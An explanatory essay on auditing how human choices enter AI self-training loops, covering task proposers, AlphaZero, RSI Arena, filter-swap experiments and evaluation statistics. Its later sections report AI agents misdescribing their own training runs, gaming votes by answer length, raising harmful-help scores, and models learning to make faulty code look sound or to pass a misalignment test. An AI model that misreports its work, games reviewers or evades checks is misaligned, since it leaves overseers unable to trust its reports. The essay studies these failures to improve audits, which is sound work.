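People's influence on a loop's tasks is easiest to see in a collection of human problems, such as the million that AlphaProof's training drew on. People chose and worded the questions, and often simplified them to give neat answers. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic generator removes most of this influence, but someone still decided that it would use whole numbers up to 100, squares, cubes and the four basic operations.

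Since 2025, developers have increasingly let models invent their own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model alternates between proposing programming tasks and solving them, without being given a collection of problems or an answer key. As proposer, the model sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input. The computer runs the program to check that it works, is safe and gives the same output each time, then records the output. As solver, the model might then have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples.

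The proposer needs some reason to prefer one task to another, however. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) notes that such systems usually steer towards tasks that the solver gets right some of the time. A simple score of this kind is

1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise,

where s is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts scores 0.875, and one that it always or never solves scores nothing. In this sense, "interesting" means difficult but possible for the current model.

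That score involves no human judgment of the task, but it also doesn't distinguish worthwhile problems from pointless ones. Suppose a solver succeeds once in eight attempts at counting the divisors of a large number, and equally often at reversing its digits, deleting every third one and multiplying the rest by 7. Both tasks score 0.875. How often each appears depends on the proposer's tendencies, which come mostly from human text at first and may later drift. People also chose the programming language, the kinds of task and the score itself.

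Theorem provers can work in a similar way. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats two theorems as neighbours if every prover in a given class succeeds on both about equally often. An algorithm can then look for new conjectures among a theorem's neighbours. This definition doesn't depend on what the theorems are about or whether a mathematician would care about them. But if the class consists of pretrained language models, two theorems may be neighbours partly because human textbooks cover both at length.

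Several systems from 2026 try to steer the proposer towards more useful tasks, and the method determines where human choice comes back in. *CompassPlay* (2026) starts with a fixed set of reference problems and solutions. For each proposed task, it calculates how learning the solution would change the solver's weights, and compares this with the change from learning the reference solutions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, so it is highest when both would move the weights in the same direction. In the programming version, the proposer never sees the reference problems, but the choice of those problems still shapes what it learns to propose.

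*Explorer-Zero* has the proposer act in an environment first, builds a task from steps that worked, and uses the states along the way as checkpoints for partial credit. It also describes J-Zero, which uses a learned judge for open-ended tasks. In G-Zero, a system in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model writes a hint, and the reward depends on how much the hint changes the solver's predictions rather than on an external judge.

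| System | What earns the reward or guides the tasks | Where people's choices remain |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The solver's success rate | Programming language, kinds of task, starting model |
| CompassPlay | Similarity to learning from reference problems | The reference problems |
| Explorer-Zero | Steps that worked in an environment | The design of the environment |
| J-Zero | A learned judge | The judge's training or criteria |
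| G-Zero | How far a hint changes the solver's predictions | Mostly the starting model |

Each of these systems starts with a language model trained on human text. A label such as "zero data" can therefore be true of the problem collection even though the loop still contains a great deal of human information.

### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, came closer to learning without human input. Its network started with random weights and trained on no human games. It didn't need a measure of which tasks were interesting, because playing an opponent of its own strength kept the difficulty about right. People still chose the game and designed the network and the search. Generations of players had also shaped the rules of chess into something people enjoy.

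Even so, its network came to contain human ideas. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probing, which means training a simple model to predict a concept, such as which side has the stronger pieces, from a network's internal activity. If the predictions are accurate for new positions, the network holds the information in an accessible form. The simple models could predict many human chess concepts, and many of these became predictable around the time AlphaZero's opening knowledge was developing fastest.

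AlphaZero could arrive at some of the same ideas as human chess players without learning about people, because some ideas help anyone who wants to win the game. Similarly, two pupils who have never met may both discover that factorising 360 is a quick way to count its divisors, without learning anything about each other. AlphaZero's network and human chess thinking share mutual information because both depend on the rules. Someone who already knew everything that follows from the rules would learn nothing more about human players from the network.

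*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked at differences as well, and found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games. The researchers extracted some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts and had four leading grandmasters study positions that illustrated them, to test whether people could understand and apply the ideas. They also point out that AlphaZero evaluates positions on the assumption of perfect play. It did not need to learn which positions make a tired opponent blunder, a subject human professionals know a lot about. AlphaZero therefore lacked the kind of knowledge that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, even though it shared many human concepts.

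One way to tell whether a feature comes from the rules or from people is to ask whether it would still exist if people had been different and the rules had stayed the same. In chess, the value of a queen would probably survive because it follows from how the queen moves, but the names of openings, which AlphaZero never learned, would not.

The test is much harder to apply to a language model that trains with a proof checker. If the model counts the divisors of 360 by factorising, training may have favoured that method because it works, or the model may have copied it from thousands of school textbooks. AlphaZero shows that the first explanation is possible, but we can rule out the second for AlphaZero only because it was never trained on textbooks.

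## Auditing a loop and deciding where people should take part

AlphaZero's developers could name everything that went into it, but an auditor of a loop built on a language model has to reconstruct that list. The auditor first lists the human decisions, then works out how each could have reached the model, trains again with only the filter changed, and finally tests what the resulting models can predict about people.

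### List every human decision

A person's decision belongs on the list if a different choice might have changed the trained model. The choice of starting model, tasks and verifier is easy to remember. Other decisions are easier to overlook because they seem routine, such as rerunning a job, fixing a bug after somebody noticed odd outputs, stopping early, or choosing a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). Publication decisions also count, because other teams build on published models. If a team releases only the run its staff liked best, their preferences influence the next team's starting model.

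*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains an unusually full record of such decisions. Ten AI agents each got the same base model and six days to turn it into a useful assistant, and no person chose the data or wrote the training code. Visitors then compared the assistants' answers in blind votes, and the agents had three more days to improve their models using those votes.

People still intervened during the run. When the organisers saw GPUs idle because some jobs had reserved too much memory, they capped the memory each job could request, and one agent changed its evaluation jobs a minute later. The organisers also decided which votes to count, and 1,291 of the 1,685 votes in the first round passed their checks. One agent made five submissions that changed only the system prompt or sampling settings, so a record of the weights would not have shown these changes.

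An auditor should build the list from job logs, version histories and messages, and only then ask the staff what is missing. Written summaries are less reliable. When Huang and colleagues compared the agents' own descriptions of their models with the run records, some descriptions had the wrong training counts or hardware.

### Assign each decision to a route

The five routes are the starting model, the tasks, the verifier's rule, operators' interventions and people's decisions about individual outputs. Li and colleagues' definition of an external signal helps in doubtful cases. An external signal is anything that influences which outputs the loop keeps and is not already determined by the model's own output distribution. A person who deletes strange-looking proofs before training supplies such a signal, even if Lean accepted them all.

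Most of the other cases depend on timing. A test written before anyone has seen the outputs is part of the rule. Adding a test because someone disliked an output is an operator's intervention, even though the test becomes part of the rule for later rounds.

The decisions in this table are invented, and the last column gives the most that each could convey.

| Decision | Route | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
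| Choosing one of eight base models | Starting model | 3 bits, plus whatever the model contains |
| Dropping problems that look dull | Tasks | 1 bit per problem |
| Requiring dates with the month first | Verifier's rule | The length of the test |
| Rerunning a job because its outputs looked odd | Operators' interventions | 1 bit |
| Picking one of 17 checkpoints | Operators' interventions | 4.1 bits |
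| Picking one of four passing outputs | Decisions about outputs | 2 bits each time |
| Publishing one of five results | The next loop's starting model | 2.3 bits |

A ceiling on information doesn't show whether the information concerns people. The memory cap in RSI Arena could have conveyed a few bits, but hardly any about what users like. The votes are more relevant, but each had four possible outcomes (either answer, a tie, or both bad) and so conveyed at most 2 bits. No agent received more than 276 votes, so votes conveyed at most 552 bits to any one agent. The agents also received the visitors' questions in full, and these reveal far more about what people want help with. The questions belong under tasks, and an auditor who counted only votes would miss them.

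### Change only the filter

The list shows where information could have entered, but not how much the model learned from it. RSI Arena's results don't show that either. After the agents received the votes, eight of the ten models improved relative to a reference model from NVIDIA. But the agents also had three more days of training, and the second round of voting used a separate arena, so Huang and colleagues say the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

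A filter-swap comparison does isolate it. The starting model writes one shared pool of outputs, say 16 for each of 2,000 tasks, and the verifier checks them all. The developers leave out any task with no passing output, then build three training sets, each with one output per task:

- The verifier set contains a passing output chosen at random.
- The human set contains the passing output that people like best.
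- The random set contains any output, whether or not it passed.

The developers train a fresh copy of the starting model on each set with the same settings, and use the last checkpoint so that nobody has to pick one. Any consistent difference between the models trained on the first two sets comes from people's choices among passing outputs. To learn how people's mistakes about correctness affect a model, the developers can add a set that people choose from the whole pool without seeing the verdicts.

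Published results show why comparisons of filtered and unfiltered training data should use the same number of outputs. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a model trained on 2,322 outputs that a judge had accepted completed 41.5% of a set of web tasks, while a model trained on all 2,999 outputs completed 37.0%. Filtering evidently helped, since the model trained on fewer examples did better, but the 4.5-point gap combines the benefit of better examples with any harm from having 677 fewer.

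A control set can also contain the wrong examples. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) used a control set that was meant to contain only coding tasks its judge had rejected. It needed 2,086 rejected tasks from one source but had only 1,429, so it took the other 657 from tasks the judge had accepted. Nearly a third of that part of the control set had therefore passed the filter being tested, which would tend to make the filter look less effective.

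The random set shows what training achieves without a filter. In one test from *MetaCurate* (2026), a coding model reached 60.3% with the best filter and 58.7% with a random selection, so the filter could account for less than two points of the score.

If a learned judge replaces the people, the developers have to hold its base model fixed too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on the same data still differed in their values when they were built on different base models. It also helps if the starting model has no strong leanings. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of training stages. The researchers trained on balanced data before the last stage, so most models began that stage without a strong preference for either of the two groups under study.

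Even when the two sets have the same number of outputs, the human set will contain more text if people pick longer solutions. That is a real effect of the filter, but a further run with sets matched for length would show how much of the difference between the models it explains. The developers should also repeat every run with different random seeds, because two runs with the same filter won't produce identical models. The shared pool works for only one round, since each model generates its own outputs after that. A comparison over several rounds is still useful, but it measures the filter's initial effect together with the later effects that compound from it.

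### Test what each model can predict about people

The auditor now takes new tasks, shows each model two outputs that pass the verifier, and asks which one people preferred. If the model trained on the human set beats the starting model, people's choices may have taught it something about people. It should also beat the model trained on the verifier set, because practice on correct code alone can make a model better at reading code, which may bring out knowledge of people it already had from pretraining.

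Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) report the closest published test in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. They collected 2,944 pairs of working Python programs that differed in their comments, modularity, efficiency or readability. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale with no neutral option. Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, so even a perfect model of the typical programmer would often be wrong about an individual programmer.

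Mokhova and colleagues then had language models rate the same pairs. GPT-5 mini's ratings had nearly the same overall distribution as the experts', but on individual pairs they differed from the experts' average by 1.85 points. Llama 3 70B's ratings were far more extreme, yet they differed by only 1.54 points. An audit should therefore score each prediction separately, because a model can match the overall distribution without correctly predicting which program people prefer in each pair.

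The order of the outputs also affects which one a judge chooses. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 mini kept its choice in only 63% of cases when the two programs changed places, and Qwen3-8B never did. People show a milder position bias. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) found that people choosing between two equally simple optimal solutions to a problem picked the one on the right only about 45% of the time. Both models and people should therefore see the pairs in varied order.

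Two outputs that pass the verifier can still differ in objective quality. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that correctness and instruction-following together predict people's preferences about code much better than either does alone. If one program in a pair ignores an instruction, a model can predict the human choice without any information about taste, so the auditor should remove such pairs.

A rule that always picks the longer output is a useful baseline for a reward model. In RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive first-round votes. One agent later used a reward model to choose prompts and checkpoints, although the agent's own measurement showed that the model agreed with the votes only about as well as length did. A reward model that can't beat the length rule may have learned only that people prefer longer answers.

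The auditor should also use two groups of people: the reviewers who chose the training outputs, and people who had no part in the loop. A model that predicts only the first group has learned those reviewers' habits, while one that predicts both equally well has probably learned something more widely shared. If training has several stages, the auditor should test a checkpoint from each. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers set most of a model's values and that later training on common preference datasets changed them little. An auditor who tests only the finished model could therefore attribute its values to the wrong stage.

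### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 pairs of outputs, and people preferred the first output in exactly 500 of them, so always answering "first" scores 50%. The starting model predicts 54% of the choices correctly, the model trained on the verifier set 55%, and the model trained on the human set 58%.

The standard error of the 58% is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about three points, so the true figure probably lies between 55% and 61%.

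Fano's inequality turns this accuracy into a minimum amount of information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the version for a balanced choice between two options:

I(choice; prediction) ≥ 1 − h(error rate),

where h is the entropy formula used earlier for acceptance decisions. Before the prediction, the human choice is worth 1 bit. Once the prediction is known, the only remaining doubt is whether it is right, and with a 42% error rate that doubt is worth at most h(0.42) = 0.98 bits. The prediction therefore supplies at least about 0.02 bits per pair. At the two ends of the margin the minimum is 0.007 and 0.035 bits.

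The model may have learned much more than its predictions show. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) notes that a bound of this kind can be far too low. The auditor also can't multiply 0.02 by 1,000 and conclude that the model has learned 20 bits about people, because a single fact, such as that people generally prefer short functions, could improve its predictions on any number of pairs.

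To compare two models, the auditor should look at the pairs that only one of them gets right. The standard error of the gap between their scores, counted in pairs, is roughly the square root of the number of those pairs.

| Comparison | Only the first model is right | Only the second is right | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human set against starting model | 90 | 50 | 4 points | 2.3 points |
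| Human set against verifier set | 80 | 50 | 3 points | 2.2 points |
| Verifier set against starting model | 60 | 50 | 1 point | 2.1 points |

The first two gaps are larger than their margins, so people's choices among passing outputs probably taught the model something about people. If the auditor had treated the first comparison as two separate samples, the margin would have been 4.3 points and the gap would have looked like chance. Both *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommend comparing models question by question for this reason. The auditor still needs repeated training runs, because these margins account only for the choice of pairs and not for variation between runs.

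Human choices are hard to predict, so an accuracy of 58% is less weak than it may sound. In *DualEval* (2026), a publicly available reward model picked the response people preferred in 57.3% of 195 coding pairs, and a proprietary one did so in 73.9%. Those pairs were not matched for correctness, which should have made the task easier.

### What a null result leaves open

The one-point gap between the verifier-trained model and the starting model is a null result, which means only that this test did not detect a difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, suggests reporting how large an effect such a test could have missed. The smallest change that a test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which here is 2.9 points. The data are also compatible with an improvement of up to about 2.7 points. Using four times as many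 pairs would halve the smallest detectable change.

More pairs won't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A model might have learned which bugs reviewers overlook and still fail a question about whether they prefer short functions. It might also have learned something it uses only in certain conditions. Kaplan trained a Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions such as whether it would accept more resources than a task required. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved almost exactly like a model trained on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often.

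Internal readings from the models shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, even where the answers with reasoning did not change. An auditor with access to the weights could also probe each model for human choices, as researchers probed AlphaZero for chess concepts. If the probe works better on the trained model than on the starting model, training has made information about people easier to extract, even if the model's answers don't reveal it.

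Kaplan also tested models trained with known shares of harmful advice, to find out how large the share had to be for the test to detect it. The equivalent here is to train copies of the starting model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 human choices. If even the copy trained on 10,000 choices predicts no better than the starting model, the test is too weak for a null result to be reassuring.

### Three places to put people

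A developer can use the audit to find out how much a model learns about people from a filter. Whether that is desirable depends on what the outputs are for and who will review them later.

| Arrangement | Gain in usefulness | Loss of independence |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier in training, people reviewing only final outputs | Correctness, and whatever the rule covers | Least, mainly through redesign after rejections |
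| A verifier first, people choosing among what passes | Readability, style and other unwritten requirements | The model can learn what appeals to reviewers wherever the verifier doesn't check |
| People alone | Works where nobody can write a verifier | Most, because it includes reviewers' mistakes about correctness |

The first arrangement suits mathematics with carefully checked formal statements. It suits software less well, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

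For software, putting a verifier before the reviewers saves them a lot of reading. If one attempt in eight passes, they read about four programs instead of 32. The order can also change the result. Of the eight solutions about the divisors of 360, two match the answer key, and the tutor would pick the one with the exponents over the lucky guess. If the tutor chose a favourite before the key was applied, it might be the tidy list that ends in 22, which the key would reject, leaving no training data for that question. If the tutor and the key each simply accept or reject every solution, the same solutions survive in either order.

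The verifier determines how much independence this arrangement loses. With a proof checker and a faithful formal statement, human choices can make the accepted proofs more appealing but can't make them invalid. With a test suite, some passing programs contain bugs that the tests don't reach. Reviewers will prefer the programs that look sound, and the model can learn what makes a faulty program look sound. The final reviewers should therefore be different people, with tools or information that the first group lacked. Li and colleagues point out that random disagreements tend to cancel out in training while systematic bias accumulates, so rotating reviewers removes individual quirks but not habits their whole profession shares.

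Kumar and Garrabrant would probably object to this kind of compromise. They argue that developers should decide early whether modelling people is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not do it at all. That advice is most persuasive for systems that can manipulate their reviewers. For an ordinary coding model, unreadable code is a certain drawback, and a separate group of final reviewers can limit the harm.

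Developers can also train on some criteria and hold others back for auditing. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some imperfect measures of what people want are better suited to training and others to being held back. A team might let reviewers choose the most readable program during training but keep its security review out of the loop, because code that only looks secure does more damage than code that only looks readable.

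When people are the only filter, nothing in the loop catches what they miss. The second stage of RSI Arena gives some idea of the result, although the agents could also use other data. The models' human ratings rose by a median of 28 points relative to the reference model, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 54%, while their benchmark results hardly changed. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on the votes. Nobody had asked the agents to make their models safe, and the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters even though its score for giving harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

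### What happens when reviewers say no

Even when people take no part in the acceptance step, their judgement still has an influence whenever developers redesign a model that reviewers rejected. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it a weaker pressure than training on reviewers' decisions.

How strongly a pass suggests that a model is sound depends on what the developers change after a failure. An online essay, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, works through a case in which only 10% of training ideas produce a sound model. A final test passes 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones. If the developers discard each failure and try an unrelated idea, then out of 100 models, 9 sound and 9 unsound ones pass. Half the models that pass are therefore sound, regardless of how many attempts came before. Getting a pass takes between five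 and six attempts on average.

Now suppose the developers repair each rejected model by removing whatever the test detected. In the worst case, all 100 models eventually pass and only 10% of them are sound, the same as with no test. The essay uses the same 10% figure for training directly against a test that is easy to evade. Most real redesign falls between a fresh start and a repair, because developers learn from earlier failures. Commenters on the essay noted that different ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so each new attempt may be less independent of earlier ones than the calculation assumes.

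Choosing the best of many versions also inflates the winner's score. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that the average overstatement is at most

σ√(2I),

where σ measures the random variation in each score and I is the mutual information between the scores and the choice, in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69). For the best of m versions, I is at most ln m. If a team trains 16 equally good versions and chance moves each review score by about 2 points, the best score can overstate that version's quality by up to 2 × √(2 ln 16), or 4.7 points on average. The bias disappears if new reviewers, whose scores played no part in the choice, rate the winner.

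A record of redesign should therefore contain, for every version that people reviewed:

- what the reviewers saw, their verdict and any reasons they gave
- what the developers changed, and which other changes they considered
- whether the next version was a fresh start or a repair
- who reviewed the next version, and whether they had seen an earlier one

Anyone who publishes the final approval should state how many versions came before it. A pass on the first attempt is much better evidence than a pass on the twelfth, particularly if the same reviewers explained what was wrong with the first eleven. It also helps to keep one group of reviewers in reserve and use them only once, because after they reject a version, their judgments also shape the redesign.

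### Signs that a verifier-only loop has people in it

Developers can describe a loop as verifier-only in good faith and still be wrong. Some of the signs are easy to check:

- A learned judge chooses or rewrites the tasks. In *Arctic-SWE*, a language model rejected 30.0% of coding tasks because their tests were too loose, although those tests had passed the standard check, and rewrote the issue text of another 16.4%. A program that runs tests may make every later decision, but the judge's idea of a good task is already in the data.
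- The rule changed after somebody read the outputs. A new test, a corrected statement or a different length limit may be a sensible fix, but a person's reaction prompted it.
- The verifier ranks outputs that pass, or compares them with examples that people wrote.
- Staff picked the checkpoint by chatting with several versions, or can't say why they picked it.
- Tasks disappear between rounds, and the logs give no reason.

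The most direct check is to run the verifier again. Because its rule is fixed, an auditor with the stored outputs, the rule and any random numbers used for sampling should be able to reproduce the training set exactly. If 5,000 outputs passed and the model trained on only 4,800 of them, something other than the verifier removed the other 200, and the auditor should find out who or what removed them.
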